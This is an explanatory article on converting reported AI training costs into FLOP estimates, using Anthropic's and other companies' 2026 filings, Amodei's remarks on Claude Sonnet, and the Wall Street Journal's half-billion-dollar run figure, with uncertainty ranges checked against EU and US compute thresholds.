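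One quarter is only a rule of thumb. The gap was seven months for GPT-4, and Epoch AI's dates for GPT-4.5 also suggest several months. An estimator should use the training dates instead of the release date when they are known. Otherwise, it helps to shift the period by a quarter in each direction and see whether a large model enters or leaves the list.

### Filings and leaks from 2026

SpaceX, which had acquired the AI company xAI, filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on 20 May. According to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* (2026), more than half of the group's $20.74 billion in capital spending for 2025 went to AI, and the AI division lost $6.36 billion that year, up from $1.56 billion in 2024.

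Neither figure is enough to estimate one model's training compute. At the $79,000 per installed Blackwell chip estimated earlier, $10.4 billion would buy about 130,000 chips, but we would still need to know how long the training run lasted. SpaceX has also rented a large part of its capacity to Anthropic. A loss is even less useful, because it depends on revenue as well as costs.

Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The filing contains the most useful compute line items of any leading American developer, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks them down.

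| Compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

This is enough for step 2, with d at about 66% for the first half of 2026. The development figure includes Anthropic staff using Claude in their work, so it does not measure model development alone. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost among them.

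Applying the shares of 9.6% and 22.6% to $5.93 billion gives $570 million to $1.3 billion for final runs. Converting that to FLOP is much harder because Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and the filing doesn't break down spending by chip. The rates calculated earlier for Nvidia hardware range from 1.3e17 FLOP per dollar for a B300 at November's rental price to 7.3e17 for an H100 on a 2025 contract. At those rates, all the final runs together would total between 7e25 and 1e27 FLOP. TPUs or Trainium chips could extend that range in either direction, since the filing gives neither price.

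Anthropic may also have paid for chip-hours it didn't use. It records the expense when capacity becomes available, and its contracts with Google and Amazon require minimum payments regardless of use. Idle time was probably small in this period, because Anthropic reports that demand exceeded its available compute. To cover the shortage, it bought some short-term capacity, which typically costs more per unit and would raise the average price.

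Rapid growth makes the lag important. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and it earned $2.08 per dollar of compute, so compute cost about $5.6 billion that quarter, up from $3.4 billion in the first. Epoch AI's figure for the third quarter is nearly $10 billion. Matching a model to the wrong quarter would therefore change the sum by 65–80%. The yearly total is too coarse for the same reason. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), about $5 billion of it in the second half.

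The largest numbers in the coverage of Anthropic's filing are its future commitments, which Tom's Hardware adds up to roughly $800 billion. These commitments run into the 2030s and mix minimum payments, upper limits and estimates. Anthropic left its own total blank. Nobody can assign the commitments to a particular model, and much of the capacity they pay for will serve customers.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing that it has postponed until 2027, so its compute line items are not public. Fortune (2026) reports from leaked accounts that its costs and expenses totaled $34 billion in 2025, a figure much too broad to convert into training compute. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports $19.18 billion for research and development, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft.

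If the whole Microsoft payment was for compute, the same two shares give $1.0 billion to $2.4 billion for OpenAI's final runs. That range could be too high, since some of the payment may have been for other things, or too low, since OpenAI may have bought research computing elsewhere. Using OpenAI's 2024 share for 2025 also assumes that the company divided its budget the same way after a year in which its development costs more than doubled.

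New prospectuses could eventually provide a second set of figures for MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). MiniMax signed an agreement in May 2026 to prepare for a listing in mainland China, and Z.ai is planning one too, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). If the new documents report development compute for a later period, researchers can recalculate each company's share and see how much it changes from year to year.

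## Putting a range on the estimate: the Claude Sonnet remarks and a half-billion-dollar run

The simplest way to put a range on a conversion is to set every uncertain input to its low end, then to its high end. For GPT-4.5 that gave 6e25 to 4.9e26 FLOP. This range is usually too wide, because the estimates of dollars, price and utilization are unlikely to all be badly wrong in the same direction. A better range needs a rule for combining the errors, which a remark by Amodei about one of Anthropic's models can illustrate.

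### "A few $10M's"

In January 2025, when people were comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with American budgets, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "cost a few $10M's to train (I won't give an exact number)". He added that Anthropic had trained the model nine to twelve months earlier, without involving a larger or more expensive model.

In the remark, Amodei, the company's chief executive, names a model and describes a finished run. The scope is also fairly clear, because he was answering a comparison with DeepSeek's figure for a final run, and in a footnote he separates the cost of training a specific model from the "much higher" cost of all research and development. The natural reading is therefore s = 1. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* quotes the remark correctly but blurs this distinction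 slightly by also writing that the model cost less "to develop" than rumored.

A reasonable reading of "a few" tens of millions is $20–50 million, with a one-in-ten chance that the true cost was below that range and a one-in-ten chance that it was above. Amodei's essay gives a rough check on the upper end. He argued that if DeepSeek-V3 had cost about eight times less than American models from a year before, it would only have matched the usual fall in costs, and that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best". Eight times DeepSeek-V3's reported $5.6 million is about $45 million, so Sonnet probably cost no more than that.

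For the other inputs, suppose that Anthropic rented H100s at $1.50–$3.00 an hour and reached 30–50% utilization, again with a 10% chance that the true value is below each range and a 10% chance that it is above. Epoch AI used the same prices for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained a few months later.

### Combining the errors by hand

The conversion only multiplies and divides, so errors act as ratios. If the price was half what the estimator assumed, the compute doubles, whatever the other inputs are. Log-normal distributions suit this kind of error. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which means that it can't be negative and is as likely to be half the middle value as double it. Multiplying log-normal quantities also gives another log-normal quantity, so a calculator is enough to combine them:

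1. Find the middle of each range as the geometric mean of its two ends.
2. Put the middles into the formula to get the median estimate.
3. Find the spread of each input, σ, by dividing the natural logarithm of (high ÷ low) by 2.563. In a bell curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.563 standard deviations apart.
4. Square the spreads, add them, and take the square root.
5. Multiply the combined spread by 1.645 and raise e to that power. Dividing and multiplying the median by the result gives the 90% range.

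| Input | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Middle | σ | σ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the run | $20 million | $50 million | $31.6 million | 0.358 | 0.128 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 | 0.270 | 0.073 |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% | 38.7% | 0.199 | 0.040 |
| Combined | | | | 0.490 | 0.241 |

The central values of the inputs give 14.9 million chip-hours and about 2.1e25 FLOP. Their combined standard deviation is 0.490 in natural-log units, which gives a factor of e^(1.645 × 0.490) ≈ 2.24 for a 90% range. Dividing and multiplying the central estimate by that factor gives about 0.9e25 to 4.6e25 FLOP. Setting all the inputs to their extremes would have given 0.7e25 to 5.9e25 FLOP.

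The vagueness of "a few" accounts for 53% of the sum of the squares, the price for 30% and utilization for 17%. Knowing the exact cost would narrow the factor from 2.24 to 1.74, while knowing Anthropic's exact utilization would only narrow it to 2.09.

The rule roughly reproduces the error ranges that Cottier and colleagues got by simulation. For GPUs, their two largest uncertainties were a factor of two in price and a factor of three in chip-hours. The rule combines these into a factor of 3.7, and the simulation gave a range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. For TPUs, where the price uncertainty was a factor of four, the rule gives a factor of 5.9 and the simulation gave 0.2 to 5 times the estimate.

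The researchers also set some ranges wider than their data. They had three values for the ratio between a server's price and the price of its chips, all between 1.54 and 1.69, but assumed a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.1. This is sensible because a few observations rarely include the extremes. They used normal rather than log-normal distributions for utilization and depreciation, which makes little difference for a range as narrow as 30–50%.

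### Inputs that move together

Adding the squares is only correct if the inputs are independent, and some of them aren't. Newer chips are faster and cost more per hour, so not knowing which chip was used makes both the peak performance and the price uncertain.

A run in late 2026 might have used either H100s at $2.74 an hour or B300s at $10.85. At 35% utilization, a dollar buys 4.5e17 FLOP on the H100 and 2.6e17 on the B300, which differ by a factor of 1.7. A simulation that draws the chip and the price independently will sometimes pair a B300 with the H100's price, which gives 1.0e18 FLOP per dollar, and sometimes an H100 with the B300's price, which gives 1.1e17. Those results differ by a factor of nine, even though neither chip was offered at the other's price.

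Ignoring the connection between chip type and utilization can also make a range too narrow. Utilization seems to be lower on Blackwell chips, perhaps 15–35%. Using the middle of that range for the B300 widens the gap between the two chips from a factor of 1.7 to 2.7.

Price and utilization can also be correlated when the chip is known. A cluster with faster networking probably rents for more and wastes less time, and in that case the errors partly cancel, because the more expensive hours do more work. The correction subtracts 2 × ρ × σ(price) × σ(utilization) from the sum of squares, where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two inputs. With ρ = 0.5, the Sonnet range shrinks to 1.0e25–4.2e25. With ρ = −0.5, it grows to 0.8e25–5.0e25. These changes are small because most of the uncertainty comes from the dollar figure, so it's usually fine to ignore the correlation for a single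 known chip, but not for an unknown one.

### Simulating unknown chips and scope

The hand method works badly for uncertainty about scope, which is a choice between a few separate readings and doesn't look like a bell curve. A simulation handles it easily, and can respect the link between chip and price by drawing the inputs in order:

1. Pick a reading of the scope, according to how likely each one is.
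2. Pick a chip, then draw a price and a utilization from the ranges for that chip.
3. Draw a dollar figure. If the reading includes experiments, also draw a multiplier and divide by it.
4. Calculate the FLOP and store the result.
5. Repeat at least 10,000 times and sort the results. With 10,000 draws, the 500th and 9,500th values are the ends of the 90% range, and the fraction of results above a threshold is the chance that the model exceeded it.

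For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the H100 was only an assumption. *Compute-intensive models*, a public copy of Epoch AI's data, lists no training hardware for the model, and Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon whose contract prices are unknown. If Anthropic had used A100s at the 2022 three-year price of $1.71, the median would drop to 8e24. The table below makes a rough allowance for uncertainty about the chip, using a factor of two in either direction, again as the 10th and 90th percentiles.

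The second row keeps the H100 but uses 20–35% utilization, which fit the open models better when counting all the hours a customer pays for. The last row also allows a one-in-four chance that Amodei meant development compute, using the 2024 multiplier of 1.2 to 4.

| Assumptions | Median | 90% range | Chance above 1e25 | Chance above 1e26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, final run, 30–50% utilization | 2.1e25 | 0.9e25–4.6e25 | 93% | Under 0.1% |
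| H100, final run, 20–35% utilization | 1.4e25 | 0.6e25–3.2e25 | 75% | Under 0.1% |
| Unknown chip, final run, 30–50% utilization | 2.1e25 | 0.6e25–6.8e25 | 84% | 1.5% |
| Unknown chip, possibly including experiments | 1.7e25 | 0.4e25–6.3e25 | 75% | 1% |

The price range may also be too low for early 2024, when Anthropic trained the model. At $4 an hour, the first median would be 1.1e25.

Epoch AI estimates 3.6e25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is above every median in the table but within every range except the one for 20–35% utilization, which ends below it. Epoch AI derived the figure from benchmark scores, so it is an independent check on the conversion. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from the rest, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model,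 which the method put at 4.6e24 instead of 1.0e24. If Sonnet was also more efficient than the models in the comparison, 3.6e25 is too high. Someone who trusts both methods about equally could take the geometric mean of 3.6e25 and the last row's 1.7e25, which is 2.5e25.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: a cost with a compute limit

Developers almost never give both a cost and a statement about compute for the same closed model, but Anthropic did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In February 2025, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick reviewed the model in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, and placed it in his newest generation of models, which began at 1e26 FLOP. After he published, Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. Mollick then moved the model out of the newest generation.

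The two statements are consistent. If the run cost $20–50 million, an H100 conversion puts the chance of exceeding 1e26 below 0.1%, so the cost alone would have led to the same conclusion. Anthropic's message is therefore a weak test of the method, because the conversion could have been several times too high and still passed. The message does rule out the 1.2e26 that results from taking $50 million at $1.50 an hour and mistakenly applying 50% utilization to the H100's FP8 peak.

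The evidence is second-hand, since Mollick paraphrased a message that Anthropic does not seem to have published. The phrase "would not be considered" is also cautious, and leaves open who is making the judgment and which training stages they count.

Epoch AI estimated from the cost remark that training took between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP, with a central value of 3.4e25, close to the geometric mean of the two ends. Another conversion of the same remark can't independently confirm that estimate. The conversion's median of 2.1e25 differs from Epoch AI's 3.4e25 only because the two assume different hardware, prices and utilization.

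Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also Anthropic's first model that could reason step by step before answering, so some of the money may have gone to reinforcement learning. If half the chip-hours had gone to it at 5% utilization, average utilization would fall to 22% and the median to 1.2e25. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for a model trained around the end of 2024. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that all companies were still spending little on reinforcement learning but were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and more.

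### Half a billion dollars for a six-month run

Two months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, the *Wall Street Journal* published a much larger figure. *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024) described delays to an OpenAI project, code-named Orion, that was supposed to become GPT-5. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, and both had disappointed its researchers.

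OODA Loop's page of the same title reproduces the opening of the article, including its statement that a six-month run "can cost around half a billion dollars" in computing, based on "public and private estimates" of different parts of the training. This is a general statement about runs of that length. The newspaper didn't attribute the figure to OpenAI or say who made the estimates.

Some retellings soon presented a typical cost as the cost of OpenAI's two specific runs. After the passage about those runs, Slashdot inserted a sentence of its own stating that each one "costs around half a billion dollars". An AI-generated abstract in an online bibliography makes the same change. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* kept both "can cost" and the reference to estimates.

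The wording also suggests that somebody calculated the figure. At the middle price of $2.12 per H100-hour, $500 million buys 236 million hours, or about 54,000 chips running for six months, which is within the range of 40,000 to 100,000 chips that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5. If the private estimates were based on an estimated cluster size and rental price, converting the total back into chip-hours mostly recovers those inputs, and the result is only as accurate as they were.

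If we nonetheless assume that one final run took 50–100% of the money, with the same prices and utilization as before, the median estimate is 2.3e26 FLOP, with a 90% range of 1.1e26 to 4.7e26 and about a 97% chance of exceeding 1e26. The log-normal range of 50–100% leaves a 10% chance that the run cost more than the total, which is impossible. Using a uniform distribution from 50% to 100% instead raises the chance of exceeding 1e26 to about 99%, so the flaw has little effect on the result.

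The 97% depends heavily on the scope, however.

| What the $500 million covered | Final run's share | Median | 90% range | Chance above 1e26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly one final run | 50–100% | 2.3e26 | 1.1e26–4.7e26 | 97% |
| Development compute, with the 2024 multiplier | 25–83% | 1.5e26 | 0.7e26–3.4e26 | 79% |
| Two runs of equal size | 25–50% each | 1.1e26 | 0.6e26–2.3e26 | 63% |
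| Development compute, with recent companies' shares | 10–23% | 4.9e25 | 2.3e25–1.1e26 | 7% |

Each row has a range of about a factor of two either way, but none of these ranges includes the uncertainty about which row is right. An estimator who gives the first row a 70% chance and the last row 30% should report a 70% chance that training compute exceeded 1e26. The phrase "a six-month training run" favors the first row, but the newspaper's unnamed sources may have included more in the cost than the phrase suggests.

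Utilization matters less. A cluster may well be interrupted during a six-month run, but even 20–35% utilization over all the paid hours only lowers the chance in the first row from 97% to 85%.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The hardware estimate discussed earlier puts its training compute above 1e26, at 1.3e26 to 2.3e26, while Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores is below that threshold, at 6.4e25. The benchmark estimate may be low, since its method can be off by a factor of five within its 90% interval, but it is a reason to distrust a probability as high as 97%.

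### Reporting the result

A bare FLOP figure hides the choices behind it, so a converted estimate should come with the reading of the scope, the chip and number format, the price, the dates, the range and a confidence grade. For the two conversions above, the record might look like this:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Half-billion-dollar run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Amodei, January 2025 | *Wall Street Journal*, December 2024, from unnamed estimates |
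| Cost | $20–50 million | $500 million |
| Scope read | Final run, with a 25% chance that it includes experiments | One final run, taking 50–100% of the cost |
| Chip and format | H100, BF16, with a factor of two for other chips | H100, BF16 |
| Price and utilization | $1.50–$3.00 per hour, 30–50% | $1.50–$3.00 per hour, 30–50% |
| Date of the run | Early 2024 | 2024, if it describes Orion |
| Median and 90% range | 1.7e25 (0.4e25–6.3e25) | 2.3e26 (1.1e26–4.7e26), or 4.9e25 if the cost covers development |
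| Grade | Likely | Likely |

The grades are Epoch AI's 90% intervals, which are within a factor of 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative", or half, one, and one and a half orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's example of "Likely" is MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single V100. Its developers reported the chip and the time but not the number format, which could change the compute estimate fourfold.

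The first Sonnet range is narrow enough for "Confident", with a factor of 2.2 either way, but only if the chip and scope are right. Allowing for uncertainty in both widens the factor to about 4, which makes the estimate "Likely". The estimate for the half-billion-dollar run is also "Likely", because the readings in its table range from 2.3e25 to 4.7e26 FLOP. An estimate based on a remark like Altman's, which gives no upper limit and no scope, can only be "Speculative".

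Epoch AI gives each model one grade, based on whichever of its compute, parameter count and dataset size is most uncertain, so the grade may not reflect the uncertainty in compute. GPT-4 is graded "Speculative", but *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% interval of only 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 for its compute. When a compute estimate comes with its own interval, that interval is a better guide to its uncertainty than the grade.

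### When a cost can settle a legal threshold

The EU's threshold is 1e25 FLOP, and US state laws such as California's use 1e26. At the middle price and utilization, an H100 gives 6.5e17 FLOP per dollar, so these thresholds correspond to final runs costing about $15 million and $154 million. The closer a run's real cost is to one of those figures, the less reliably a conversion can show whether the run crossed the threshold.

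With an exact cost, a known scope and a known chip, only price and utilization are uncertain, and the 90% range is a factor of 1.74 either way. An estimator who also doubts the chip and the scope should allow a factor of about 4, as for Sonnet. A model is on one side of the threshold with 95% probability if its cost is beyond these limits:

| Threshold | Break-even cost | Scope and chip known | Scope and chip uncertain |
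| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1e25 (EU) | $15 million | Below $9 million or above $27 million | Below $4 million or above $62 million |
| 1e26 (US states) | $154 million | Below $88 million or above $270 million | Below $38 million or above $620 million |

The limits apply to H100 runs at 2024–25 prices. A run of 1e26 FLOP on B300s would cost about $380 million at the November 2026 rental price and 35% utilization.

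The half-billion-dollar run is above the EU threshold of 1e25 on every reading, but the cost doesn't settle whether it passed 1e26. "A few tens of millions" is enough to place the two Sonnets below 1e26, but leaves a 7–25% chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below 1e25. Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, is even harder to place relative to the EU threshold. Epoch AI calculated its compute as 1.1e25 from a known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a GPU provider. Even with no doubt about scope or chip, that gives only about a 60% chance that the model exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 1e25 and another 22 that it can't confidently rule out.

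Most mistakes about what a reported cost covers make the compute estimate too high, so a low cost is usually better evidence that a model is below the threshold than a high cost is that a model is above it. The exception is a low cost that covers only a late stage of training, as DeepSeek-R1's did.

The law's definition of training may also be broader than the speaker's. The Commission counts the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, so a model whose reported cost converts to slightly less than 1e25 FLOP could still be over the threshold. Amodei's statement that no larger model was involved in training Sonnet makes a large addition from synthetic data less likely, but Anthropic could still have generated data with a model of the same size or smaller.
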